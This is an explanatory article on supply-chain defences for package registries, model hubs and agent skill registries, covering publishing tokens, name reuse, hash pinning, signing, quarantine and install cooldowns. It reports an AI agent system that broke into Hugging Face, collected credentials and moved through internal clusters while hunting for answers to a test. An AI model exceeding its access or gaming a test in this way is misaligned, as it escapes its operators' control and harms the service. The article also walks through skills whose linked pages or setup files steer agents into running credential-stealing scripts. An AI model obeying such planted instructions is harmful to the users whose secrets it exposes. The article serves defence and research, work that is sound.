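The rule about names stops a stranger from publishing a plugin that appears to come from OpenClaw. Trusted publishing for plugins works when a maintainer starts the workflow by hand, but a workflow that runs automatically when the maintainer tags a new version still needs a stored token. For skills, ClawHub's standard workflow always uses a stored token. A worm that searched developers' machines for ClawHub tokens could therefore spread through skills much as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, unless ClawHub's scanners caught it first.

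ClawHub checks that a repository exists when a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, which npm doesn't do. But ClawHub's guide describes matching the repository and workflow by name. If ClawHub doesn't also check GitHub's permanent number, it may have the same flaw that npm fixed in October. The guide also doesn't describe an equivalent of npm's staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves the finished release with two-factor login.

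That approval step could suit model hubs especially well. A maintainer can't read billions of weights, but knows whether a new version is due and can compare the uploaded file's hash with that of the original on the training machine. Many models are rarely updated after release, so the extra minute would be a small burden.

### MemTensor and packages from elsewhere

An attack in September 2026 reached an OpenClaw plugin without going through ClawHub. The plugin's developer, MemTensor, makes MemOS, an open-source system that gives language models and agents a longer memory. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported on 23 September that attackers had compromised the plugin on npm and MemTensor's MemoryOS package on PyPI. Both packages installed programs that stole developers' secrets.

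An attacker who publishes under one company's name on two registries may have had access to something used to publish to both, such as a developer's computer or a build system. ClawHub's rules about publishers did not protect users of the plugin, because the malicious version was on npm. A skill registry can strengthen its own accounts and still send people to hijacked packages on another registry. The secrets stolen in this case could also have included credentials for publishing more skills and models.

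### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, traces the attack to a malicious dataset. Two flaws let the dataset run code on a machine that processes uploaded datasets. The intruder then gained wider control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

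It turned out to be an AI agent system. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents were running on OpenAI's models and searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test called ExploitGym.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and it verified that its own software packages were clean. It closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about Hugging Face credentials it had come across, Hugging Face had already revoked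 them.

The first disclosure was necessarily incomplete. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a fuller reconstruction on 27 July added findings about customer content and that Hugging Face later corrected some details. The statement about public models is reassuring, but the incident was still a close call. An intruder with the right internal credentials could in principle replace a popular model's files without its maintainer's password or token, so security keys and trusted publishing would not prevent the attack.

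To detect such a change, users need to check the file against something the hub doesn't control, such as a hash the maintainer publishes on a separate website or a signature made with a private key kept offline. Programmers have long asked npm for such signatures, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ says npm has refused for a decade. Another replies that if attackers control the build system, it will sign their malware too. That objection is strong for packages that are built and released automatically every few days, but weaker for a model whose maintainer publishes new weights a few times a year and can sign them by hand.

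## Copied names, reused names and contents that change after a check

Many attackers don't need a maintainer's account or key, because people and agents usually ask for an upload by name. Suppose a company's security team checks and approves a model called ledgerlab/invoice-reader. An agent that asks for the model a month later gets what the team checked only if it uses that exact name, the name still belongs to the same owner, and the owner hasn't changed the files. Package registries have had trouble with all three conditions and have found partial remedies, some of which model hubs and skill registries lack.

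### Names that look like other names

Typosquatting means registering a name that people may mistake for a better-known one, such as invoice-raeder for invoice-reader. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of package names that language models invent, notes that such attacks are more than a decade older than AI-written code. It also describes two newer variants. In dependency confusion, an attacker gives a public package the same name as a company's private one, and the company's installer may fetch the public package by mistake. In slopsquatting, the attacker registers a name that language models tend to make up when they write code. An agent may invent such a name and run whatever a stranger has published under it, without first looking it up as a programmer might.

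Registries can compare each new name with existing ones. PyPI treats capital letters, hyphens, underscores and full stops as interchangeable, so nobody can register Invoice_Reader alongside invoice-reader. A broader check counts the single-character edits that turn one name into another, but it misses attackers who add a plausible word, as in invoice-reader-pro. *ConfuGuard* (2025) judges similarity with a model trained on package names. In a test with 1,239 real attacks, the model rated an imitation and its target as more similar than an unrelated pair of names about 94% of the time. The unrelated pairs were easy to tell apart because they were random names that already looked different by every method in the test. On a real registry, the hard cases are honest packages with similar names, such as an add-on named after the tool it extends.

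Comparing names is harder on Hugging Face because a model's full name includes its owner, and anyone can reuse a model name under a different owner. The fake OpenAI model of May 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied the name of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter. Ignoring capitals, "Open-OSS" is four edits away from "OpenAI", so a rule that flagged names one or two edits apart would have missed it. According to HiddenLayer, the attackers copied OpenAI's description page almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which was the malicious loader. HiddenLayer found nearly the same loader in six repositories under another account, with names that resembled those of DeepSeek, Qwen and other models.

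A larger campaign imitated Qwen2, an older family of models from Alibaba. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The attackers presented their uploads as small test models, apparently to reach people who run AI servers with graphics cards. Instead of a model, the most popular repository contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner if the user had allowed custom loading code. Hugging Face's scanners did not detect the script.

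Checking names wouldn't have helped much here, because a hub that rejected the word "Qwen" would also block many legitimate models. If Hugging Face compares new names with existing ones, that didn't stop either campaign.

Comparing contents looks more promising. A hub could detect that a new account's description page is nearly identical to OpenAI's, or that a repository presented as a Qwen2 model has no weights. Some copies are legitimate, such as conversions to another file format, so showing a notice with a link to the earlier page would be safer than blocking the upload automatically. The notice should also reach programs that download models without opening the web page.

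### Why downloads, likes and stars are weak evidence

A user who is unsure which of two similar names is real may pick the more popular one. The false privacy filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that the attackers had almost certainly inflated both counts.

The likes are the clearer evidence. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 504 had a name made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had one made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people choose names like these too, but it would be very odd for more than 98% of the accounts that liked a model to have them. Hugging Face could look for such patterns before it puts a repository on the trending list, where false popularity attracts real users.

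Download counts are hard to interpret even when nobody has faked them. The most popular false Qwen2 model had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 18 cents per download. This suggests most downloads never led to a miner running for long, though the attacker may have had other wallets. There were probably some real victims, since Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later.

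Attackers can also make a new skill look popular by adding it to a popular repository. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported an experiment by the security firm AIR, which built a skill to test whether people and scanners would trust it. AIR proposed adding the skill to a GitHub repository that already held 156 skills and had around 36,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. The repository's maintainers accepted it a few days later. Stars on GitHub apply to a whole repository, so AIR's new skill appeared to have around 36,000 of them.

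A hub could show more useful numbers, such as how many established accounts have used a model and for how long. These would be harder to fake, though an attacker who prepared accounts months ahead could still do it. They also wouldn't show whether the files have changed since those accounts used them.

### Names that pass to a new owner

Even if the user types the right name, it may no longer belong to the person who made it popular. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Unit 42, call this problem Model Namespace Reuse. When they published their report in September, anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and create models under it.

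If Ledgerlab deletes its account, programs that load ledgerlab/invoice-reader stop working, and their owners have a chance to notice. If a stranger then registers the name "ledgerlab" and uploads a model called invoice-reader, the same programs start working again with the stranger's model.

A transfer is more dangerous because the old name keeps working. If a larger company buys Ledgerlab and moves the model to its own account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their programs. But if Ledgerlab's old account is later deleted and a stranger takes the name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect. Programs that still use the old name then get the stranger's model without any interruption.

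Unit 42 tested whether an attacker could exploit abandoned Hugging Face names on two cloud services that let customers run models from the site. In Google's Vertex AI catalogue, the researchers found models whose authors no longer had a Hugging Face account. Google had marked these models as verified, but the mark meant only that they would run on Vertex AI. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and deployed it through Google's catalogue. This gave them access to the isolated environment where the model ran. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers removed their code from the models after each test.

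They also found thousands of GitHub projects, some of them well known, that referred to models by names a stranger could claim. Some of these references were in default settings, where users may never see them. Services that copy models from Hugging Face can pass on the problem. Kaggle, Google's data science site, listed several vulnerable models.

Google has since begun scanning its catalogue daily for models whose author has disappeared, and it stops customers from deploying them. This fixes most of the problem, but a stranger who claims a name between scans might still go undetected, because the name will have an owner again by the next scan.

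A hub could solve more of the problem by retiring the names of deleted accounts so that nobody can register them again. The drawback is small, since newcomers would lose only some names they might have liked. A hub that doesn't want to retire every name could retire only those of accounts whose models had more than a few downloads. Cloud catalogues could also record the account's permanent number, if the hub provides one, and reject the model if the number changes. GitHub's fix for trusted publishing on npm relies on such a number.

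PyPI has a narrower protection. Stufft (2015), in *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole*, announced that nobody could reuse a file name, even after deleting the file. Fixing a mistake in version 1.0 therefore requires a new version number. The rule also prevents a new owner from putting different code under the name of a file that people have already checked.

### Skill listings that point to GitHub

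Some skill registries depend on names that another company controls. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 different skills from GitHub and three catalogues, ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. They found that most skills are hosted on GitHub and that the catalogues mainly help people find them. The skills.sh command-line tool, for example, installs a skill by downloading its files directly from GitHub. ClawHub is an exception because it stores and distributes the files itself.

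When a GitHub user changes their account name, somebody else can claim the old name and create a repository at the address that the catalogue still lists. GitHub retires repository names only after a repository has passed a certain number of downloads, so the names of less popular ones can still be reused.

To test this safely, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned account names and checked whether GitHub would let them create the old repositories, without creating them. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and 121 skills pointed to them (77 on skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory). The researchers kept the account names so that nobody else could use them, and reported the problem to the catalogues.

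The seven repositories are a small share of the roughly 10,000 that the two catalogues referred to. The vulnerable skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. But seven is a minimum, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, and having to register GitHub accounts by hand limited how many they could check.

The study also found that about 21,800 of the listed skills were no longer in the repositories that the catalogues linked to. Most of these aren't open to takeover, because the original owner usually still controls the repository. But the catalogue's description, and any safety check it displays, may refer to files that no longer exist.

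Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that catalogues distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does, and keep copies that nobody can alter. A skill would then survive a change of GitHub account, and users would get the files that the scanners had checked. The catalogue would have to pay for storage and handle complaints about what it hosts, which may be why some prefer to only link to skills.

They also tested whether the rest of a project can help to judge a skill. Of 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, only 15 still looked suspicious after a language model compared the skill with the code and documentation around it. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but an attacker can defeat the check by cloning a whole project, so that a skill inside it fits its surroundings. The researchers' score also considers the repository's age and popularity, which might expose a recent clone,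 but these two factors make up only 30% of the score.

### Skills that turned malicious after they were listed

An attacker cloned a whole project this way in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills.

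| Date in July 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copied the project |
| 5 July | skills.sh showed the first installs, with the skill files still harmless |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker added malicious setup instructions to the skills |
| 30 July | The attacker added code that would run automatically during installation of Paperclip itself |

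A scanner that checked the skill files on 5 July would have been right to pass them, but its result was out of date six days later. Even then, each skill's main file described an ordinary task. The harmful instructions were in a separate setup document, which an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. They led the agent to run a program that collected passwords and keys.

The skills were already on the trending list on 11 July, with 46,600 installs between them. By the time Vercel and GitHub removed them on 2 August, the total had passed 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown, and Zenity Labs stresses that the installs don't represent separate users. Several of the skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so one person who installed the whole family may have been counted six times or more.

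The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July, and researchers spotted both within two hours. Both contained the malware from their first release, so the attacker had no harmless version with which to mislead a scanner or build up a reputation.

Other attackers may be planning similar changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which it believes attackers are keeping for later. Attackers can also change models after uploading them. The account behind the two malicious GGUF models of November 2026 changed their chat templates two to four days after upload. Düzgün found no earlier public report of attackers hiding a program in a model and activating it later through the template.

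### Versions that nobody can alter

Package registries limit such changes by giving each release a version number and refusing to replace its files. A maintainer can publish version 1.1, but anyone who asks for version 1.0 should keep getting the same code.

On PyPI, this protection had a gap until July 2026. A release can contain several files, such as one for Windows and one for Linux, and the installer picks the best match for the user's machine. Nobody has been able to replace an existing file since 2015, but maintainers could still add new files to a release that was years old. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version, and some users who asked for that version would have received it.

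PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) explains how the registry closed most of this gap. Its developers considered the idea in 2024 but dropped it because some projects add files later to support a new version of Python. They took it up again in March 2026, after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. Those attacks also involved a name whose contents changed. Both projects ran Trivy, a security scanner, through a ready-made GitHub Actions step, and they referred to that step by a label that could later point to different code.

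PyPI's staff measured how many projects the rule would affect before adopting it. According to a discussion among Python developers, *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, 1,295 projects had added a file at least 14 days after a release in roughly the past year. A one-day limit would have affected 2,478. The 14-day rule would therefore produce an error for two or three projects a day until maintainers got used to it. The staff also checked 15,000 of the most popular packages and found only 56 that had added support for Python 3.14 to a release more than 14 days old. Developers at a meeting in 2026 broadly agreed that such projects could publish a new version instead, and PyPI adopted the rule on 8 July.

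PyPI knows of no attack that used the gap, so the rule is a precaution. An attacker can still add a file to a release from last week. PyPI also tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because programs have no standard way to check whether a release is closed. Still, it is a good example of how to make a rule with little disruption, since PyPI could use its own records to estimate the effect on users before introducing it.

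Model hubs can't copy the rule directly, because many models don't have numbered releases. Hugging Face keeps each repository's history, so users can request an earlier state, but they get the latest one if they give only the name. A hub could let maintainers mark a state as a finished release and make that the default, so that later changes reach only the users who choose them. ClawHub already stores skill files, so it could guarantee that a version never changes, but skills.sh would first have to stop downloading whatever GitHub currently holds.

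### Loading a model by name and by hash

Users can pin a model without waiting for the hub to change its defaults. Pinning means requesting one exact version by a hash of its contents.

Suppose a company's program loads ledgerlab/invoice-reader by name. The loading library sends that name to Hugging Face, which finds the account that owns it today or follows a redirect. Hugging Face then looks up the latest commit, a saved state of the whole repository, and the library downloads the files from that commit. No one compares them with the files the company's security team approved.

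To pin the model, the team copies the 40-character hash of the commit it checked into the program's "revision" setting. Git calculates this hash from the files' contents and the history before them, so any change to a file produces a different hash. This covers the weights too, because the commit includes a separate hash for each large file. If the repository doesn't contain the requested commit, loading fails.

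| What has happened since the check | Loading by name | Loading by hash |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer improved the model | New, unchecked version | Checked version, with its old faults |
| An attacker used a stolen account to change the files | Attacker's version | Checked version |
| The owner moved the model to another account | New owner's latest version | Checked version |
| The owner deleted the account | Error | Error |
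| A stranger claimed the old name and uploaded another model | Stranger's model | Error |

An error is inconvenient, but much better than running a stranger's model. To avoid both, Unit 42 advises companies to check important models and then keep copies in their own storage.

Pinning works only if the user gives the full hash. The setting also accepts a branch name or a label such as "v1.0", and the maintainer can move either to different files. A model's configuration can also refer to loading code stored in a second repository, which needs its own hash. Pinning can't help someone who chose the wrong model, so a user who pinned the fake privacy filter would have received the same malware every time.

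Pinning to a hash also stops the user from getting corrections. This is a serious drawback for packages, because maintainers regularly fix security flaws and a pinned program keeps those flaws until somebody updates the hash. Weights need such fixes less often, so pinning is probably a better default for models than for packages. However, the loading code that comes with the weights needs updating like any other software.

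Deletion is a problem for both registries and hubs. Maintainers who delete a broken release also break the programs of everyone who has pinned it, according to one Python Enhancement Proposal, a document for discussing changes to Python. The proposal would restrict deletion and have maintainers "yank" the release instead, so that installers skip it unless a user has asked for that exact version. A hub could do the same with faulty models, as long as its staff could still remove malicious ones completely.

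### What a signed model would add

A hash proves that two files are the same, but the user has to get the right hash. A hash from a fake page will match the fake model. A signature connects the files to a particular publisher.

To sign a model, the maintainer's program calculates a hash for every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's program calculates the hashes again and checks the signature with the maintainer's public key. Someone who claimed Ledgerlab's old account name couldn't produce a valid signature without Ledgerlab's private key, so the user's program could reject the new model even if the user had asked for it by name. Unlike pinning, signing lets users accept a genuine new version without looking up another hash.

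Knowing whose key to expect is the difficult part. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their fake model with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. A program is safer if it remembers the key from the last version and stops when the key changes, but this doesn't help with a first download. A hub could help by confirming that a key belongs to OpenAI and showing this wherever a model signed with that key appears.

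Hugging Face lets maintainers sign their commits and marks the signed ones on its website. But a script that loads a model by name doesn't normally check for a signature, so few users benefit. PyPI's signed records of where a package was built have the same limitation. Signing would be much more useful if loading libraries automatically checked the signature of any model that had been signed before.

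### Text that a skill fetches from the web

Pinning and signing cover only the files in the upload, not the web pages those files link to. In AIR's experiment, the upload was a skill for building a web page for a company's brand with Stitch, a design tool from Google. The skill directed the agent to setup instructions on a documentation page whose address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR.

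At first, the address led to the real Stitch documentation. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), an audit dated 23 April, rated the skill safe and described the address as the vendor's own. A second Gen Agent Trust Hub audit, dated 2 May, also passed the skill. After many people had installed it, AIR added instructions to the page for agents to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR, which used these email addresses to count the agents it had reached.

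AIR's count was about 26,000, but The Hacker News advises caution because AIR was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The method matters more than the figure, and anyone can confirm it from the skill itself. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read the file in September, when it was still available on GitHub, and found no malicious line in it. The file's instructions were to trust the linked documentation over the agent's own knowledge and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Only the linked address was wrong, and an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

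A user who had pinned AIR's skill in April would have had the same file in June, with a matching hash, and the agent would still have run the script. Similarly, the false privacy filter's loader fetched a command from a public web page, so the attackers could switch to different malware without changing the repository. Skills by honest authors are exposed too, since an author may let a domain expire and somebody else can buy it.

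One remedy is to put the documentation inside the skill, where scanners can read it and the hash covers it. The author then has to publish a new version to change the documentation, and the registry can check that version. If a skill needs a large program from elsewhere, it could list that program's hash, and the agent host could refuse to run anything that doesn't match. Registries could also check linked pages regularly, but this protects less because a web server can send a harmless page to a scanner and a different one to an agent.

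None of this works for a skill that has to read live information, such as one that summarises news or answers email. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills which fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after a review, but such skills are too common for a registry to ban them all. Their safety depends on the limits the agent host sets.

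## How fast a bad upload is reported, blocked and removed

Some bad uploads will get past any scanner or naming rule, and the damage they do depends on how long people can install them. This exposure window runs from the upload of a bad version until nobody can install it any more. It includes the time before somebody notices and reports the problem, and the time the registry then takes to block the upload. The two delays need different remedies. For example, more staff to answer reports can shorten only the second.

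### How PyPI sped up its response

In early 2023, people who found malware on PyPI reported it by email to four administrators, most of them volunteers. For each report, an administrator inspected the package and its owner's history, usually deleted the project, and wrote back. The team removed 65 projects in 2019 and more than 12,000 in 2022.

PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* used emails from March to August 2023 to measure how quickly administrators dealt with malware reports. They dealt with most within about eight hours and almost all within a few days. Reports that arrived at night or on a weekend often took longer, and administrators occasionally overlooked one.

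The first improvement was a shared inbox that tracked each report. Before the change, administrators took more than 12 hours to answer 10% of 59 reports. Afterward, they answered all of the next 31 within 12 hours. The share answered within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%, so the benefit was in the slowest cases, though the sample is small.

In March 2024, PyPI added a malware-reporting button to each project's page. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, users have to log in, give a reason and link to the suspicious code, so administrators can go straight to the evidence. PyPI also began testing a way for vetted researchers to submit reports from their own programs.

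Until PyPI introduced quarantine in August 2024, its administrators' main way to act on a report was to delete the whole project. Deletion is practically irreversible, so administrators had to be sure before they acted, and people could install the malware in the meantime. Quarantine lets administrators stop the installs first and decide later. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change it. Researchers can still see its status, and an administrator can restore it. The controls are simple enough to use on a phone, because administrators often have to act at night or on holiday.

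In the first few months, PyPI administrators quarantined about 140 projects and released only one. That project contained disguised code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected it. Since nearly all the others were eventually removed, quarantine's main benefit so far was probably speed, though administrators may have been willing to act quickly because they could reverse a mistake.

At launch, PyPI's quarantine could only block a whole project. This works well for a new project that contains only malware, but if an attacker adds one bad version to an established project, quarantine also blocks the older, clean versions. PyPI knew this and decided to accept the disruption until such cases became common enough to justify more work.

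Quarantining a project still required an available administrator, so PyPI proposed doing it automatically when two vetted researchers, or one vetted researcher and one ordinary user, reported the project. By March 2026, a system of this kind was working. Requiring a second report protects maintainers against a single mistaken or malicious reporter. A similar rule would have kept Amazon Inspector's false reports out of OSV unless someone else had made the same mistakes.

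PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours, and all within 4 days. That is a good result for one full-time engineer and a few volunteers. These times start when a report arrives, and PyPI's annual review doesn't include how long the malware had already been available.

### LiteLLM and telnyx

Two attacks in March 2026 show both delays. LiteLLM is a Python library for sending requests to language models from many companies, and telnyx is a library for a phone and messaging service. Attackers published malicious versions of both after a compromise of the security scanner Trivy exposed a publishing token. The malware collected passwords and keys as soon as someone installed one of these versions.

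PyPI's *Incident Report* gives the times for both packages. For comparison, the table includes the August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects, with times from *Dependency cooldowns*.

| Package | Registry | Upload to first report | First report to block | Whole window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | PyPI | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx | PyPI | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
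| Nx | npm | 4 h 12 min | Under 1 h | Under 5 h 12 min |

The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs at the time were for the latest version instead of a pinned one, which is why the malware spread so fast. As with the malicious models, there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

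If PyPI had quarantined LiteLLM as soon as the first report arrived, it would have cut the window in which people could download the malware by 47%. Assuming a steady download rate, that would have prevented about 56,000 downloads, but about 62,000 would already have happened. An instant response would have helped even less with Nx, because at least 80% of its window had passed before anyone alerted npm. Shortening these windows much further would require finding the malware sooner.

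PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, but the time from first report to quarantine was 45 minutes longer than for LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine starts only after enough trusted people have reported a project. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, and telnyx may have had fewer people looking at it. Two cases are too few to compare the methods, but automatic quarantine should help most when no administrator is available.

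The annual figures can also be misleading, because most malware on PyPI is in new projects that hardly anyone installs. A four-hour response to one of those may harm no one. For LiteLLM, four hours would have meant about 188,000 downloads after the first report. A registry should therefore start with reports about the packages being downloaded fastest, and it could reasonably require less evidence before briefly quarantining a popular package's newest version. To do that without blocking older versions, it needs to be able to quarantine individual releases.

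### Waiting before installing

Users can avoid most exposure windows by waiting before they install new versions. An installer setting called a cooldown can enforce this delay by ignoring versions younger than a chosen age. PyPI gives three days as an example.

Suppose an attacker uploads a bad version of the invoice library at nine on Monday morning. An installer with a three-day cooldown reads the upload time from PyPI's index, skips the new version and installs the previous one. The installer could first install the bad version on Thursday, but if PyPI quarantines it by noon on Monday, it will be unavailable well before then.

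A short delay before installing new releases would have stopped several well-known attacks. Datadog Security Labs' *dependency cooldowns* notes that the malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, were discovered in about three hours, and that a 12-hour delay would have blocked both that attack and the one on Nx. Nesbitt (2026), in *package managers need to cool down*, cites developer William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had windows of opportunity of less than a week.

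Most of the common installers for JavaScript and Python added cooldowns between September 2025 and spring 2026, but few people turn on optional settings. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's packages. In the first ten months, 135 of them, or about 9%, adopted its cooldown. Among 75 adoptions motivated only by security, 43 followed a warning from an automated checking tool.

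A default setting now applies to the other 91%. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a new version unless the project's maintainers choose otherwise, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The delay doesn't affect developers who install packages by hand.

A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt (2026), in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, describes how an Nx contributor in May 2026 installed a malicious package 77 minutes after it was published. The project had set a seven-day cooldown, but its old version of the package manager didn't support the setting and ignored it.

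The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the invoice library, a three-day cooldown gives them three more days. Dependabot therefore exempts security updates, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when the installed version has a known flaw. These exemptions work only if somebody has published an advisory, so a fix that a maintainer releases quietly is delayed like any other release.

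### Who looks during the delay

A cooldown helps only if somebody finds the malware before the cooldown ends. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people who wait rely on others to install the new version first and get hacked. The blog post *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) raises a related doubt about Woodruff's ten attacks. The attacks had short windows when few people waited, and we don't know how long those windows would have been if everyone had waited.

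The LiteLLM case gives this objection some support. PyPI says the 13 reports about it came from concerned users, who might have had nothing to report if they had all waited three days. But researchers can also find malware without any victims, by scanning new uploads or running them on isolated machines. Trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of telnyx, and two of the research scanners described earlier together found well over 300 malicious uploads on PyPI. Cooldowns therefore seem likely to keep working as long as researchers keep examining new releases on the first day. Attackers will probably respond with malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual delay, which would make both scanning and waiting less useful.

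The free-rider essay proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold every new release for a few days before anyone could install it. During that time it would publish the changes, let outside scanners examine them and notify the maintainers. In most attacks of this kind the whole release is unauthorised, so a maintainer who hears about it in time can stop it. Debian, a version of Linux, has long done something similar, holding new packages for 2 to 10 days before moving them from its "unstable" collection to "testing".

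A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, including those who install a package by hand. But it would also delay urgent fixes for everyone unless the registry had staff to approve exceptions, as Debian's security team does. That would be a lot of extra work for a registry with one full-time safety engineer. The Ruby package server gem.coop offers a compromise by letting users install from a second address that holds back new packages for 48 hours.

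The essay also recommends a queue for agent skills, and its author plans one for Soapstones, a public collection of instructions that agents write for each other. Moderators would check each upload for attacks, and the agents' owners would check that their agents hadn't included any secrets. A queue is arguably easier to justify for skills than for packages, because few skills contain urgent security fixes and a delay of a day or two would do users little harm.

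### How long bad models and skills stayed up

PyPI's annual figures cover all its malware reports. The times below for Hugging Face and two skill registries come from individual cases that security researchers chose to publish, so they are a much weaker guide to how fast these services usually respond. Their range is still wide enough to be informative.

| Upload | Service | Upload or malicious change to public report | Report to removal |
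|---|---|---|---|
| False Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Hugging Face | Probably under a day | Under a day |
| An AI agent's 13 repositories, November 2026 | Hugging Face | Same day | Same day |
| Two GGUF models with a hidden program, November 2026 | Hugging Face | 3 and 5 days | Under 2 days |
| Three GGUF models with hostile templates, November 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 to 6 days | Under 2 days |
| Skills from the copied Paperclip project, July 2026 | skills.sh | Not known | Removed 22 days after the malicious change |
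| Skill with an oversized file, 2026 | ClawHub | Not known | At least 6 weeks |

The two versions of HiddenLayer's notice give a rough limit on how long Hugging Face took to remove the false Privacy Filter after it was reported. On the afternoon of 7 May, HiddenLayer wrote that it had reported the repository, which was still trending. By 4:14 a.m. Pacific time the next day, HiddenLayer had updated the notice to say that Hugging Face had removed the repository. Six related repositories under another account dated from 24 April. HiddenLayer doesn't say when Hugging Face removed those, but if they were still available on 7 May, they had been up for 13 days.

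The five GGUF models were discovered slowly, but the response was fairly quick. Faisal reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 28 November, the day after Düzgün published the findings. The models' combined downloads rose from 2,428 to 2,807 in the meantime, so only about 14% came after the public report. Antivirus engines had not flagged the files in Düzgün's tests. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which would leave out many language models.

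These models did far less damage than their week online might suggest. They were downloaded 2,807 times, which would have taken less than four minutes at the rate of the LiteLLM attack. Hugging Face needs to respond within two hours for the few thousand models that other people's programs download all day, but probably not for every obscure model.

ClawHub's times are even more uneven. It removed most of the ClawHavoc skills within days of Koi's report, but the skill with the oversized file stayed available for at least six weeks after JFrog described it publicly. ClawHub's staff may not have seen JFrog's blog post, since publishing a post is not the same as reporting to the registry. PyPI's reporting channel for vetted researchers is meant to prevent this by sending their findings directly to an administrator.

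A skill registry or model hub could copy PyPI's automatic quarantine with few changes. The quarantine depends on how many trusted researchers have reported an upload, so nobody would need to understand a model's weights to apply it. The hub would have to decide whom to trust, and it could start with the companies that already supply its scanners. But it should count only reports that a person has confirmed, because one scanner, SkillSpector, flagged nearly half of ClawHub's skills.

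### Would a cooldown help with models and skills?

A cooldown, in which a user's loading library ignores recent changes, would have only partly protected users in these cases. Hugging Face had disabled two of the GGUF models by 28 November, two days after their chat templates changed. With a three-day cooldown, a user of those models would have received the hidden program but not the template that prompted people to start it. The other three models were uploaded on 21 and 22 November, so a three-day cooldown would have ended before anyone reported them. A seven-day cooldown would have covered nearly all of the window.

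No common waiting period would have been long enough for the copied Paperclip skills, which stayed available for 22 days after the attacker added the malicious instructions. Even the fixed 21-day delay in Snyk's update service, which Nesbitt mentions, would have ended a day too soon. But researchers spotted the same attacker's two PyPI packages within two hours. A three-day wait is enough on PyPI because so many people examine new packages. The same wait would be much less effective on a skill registry without that scrutiny.

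Cooldowns also need a reliable upload time. Nesbitt points out that Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions, the build service, uses the date of the underlying commit. A change committed 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day check. Hugging Face stores its models in Git repositories, where the person who makes a commit can set its date. A cooldown for models should use the time the hub received the files.

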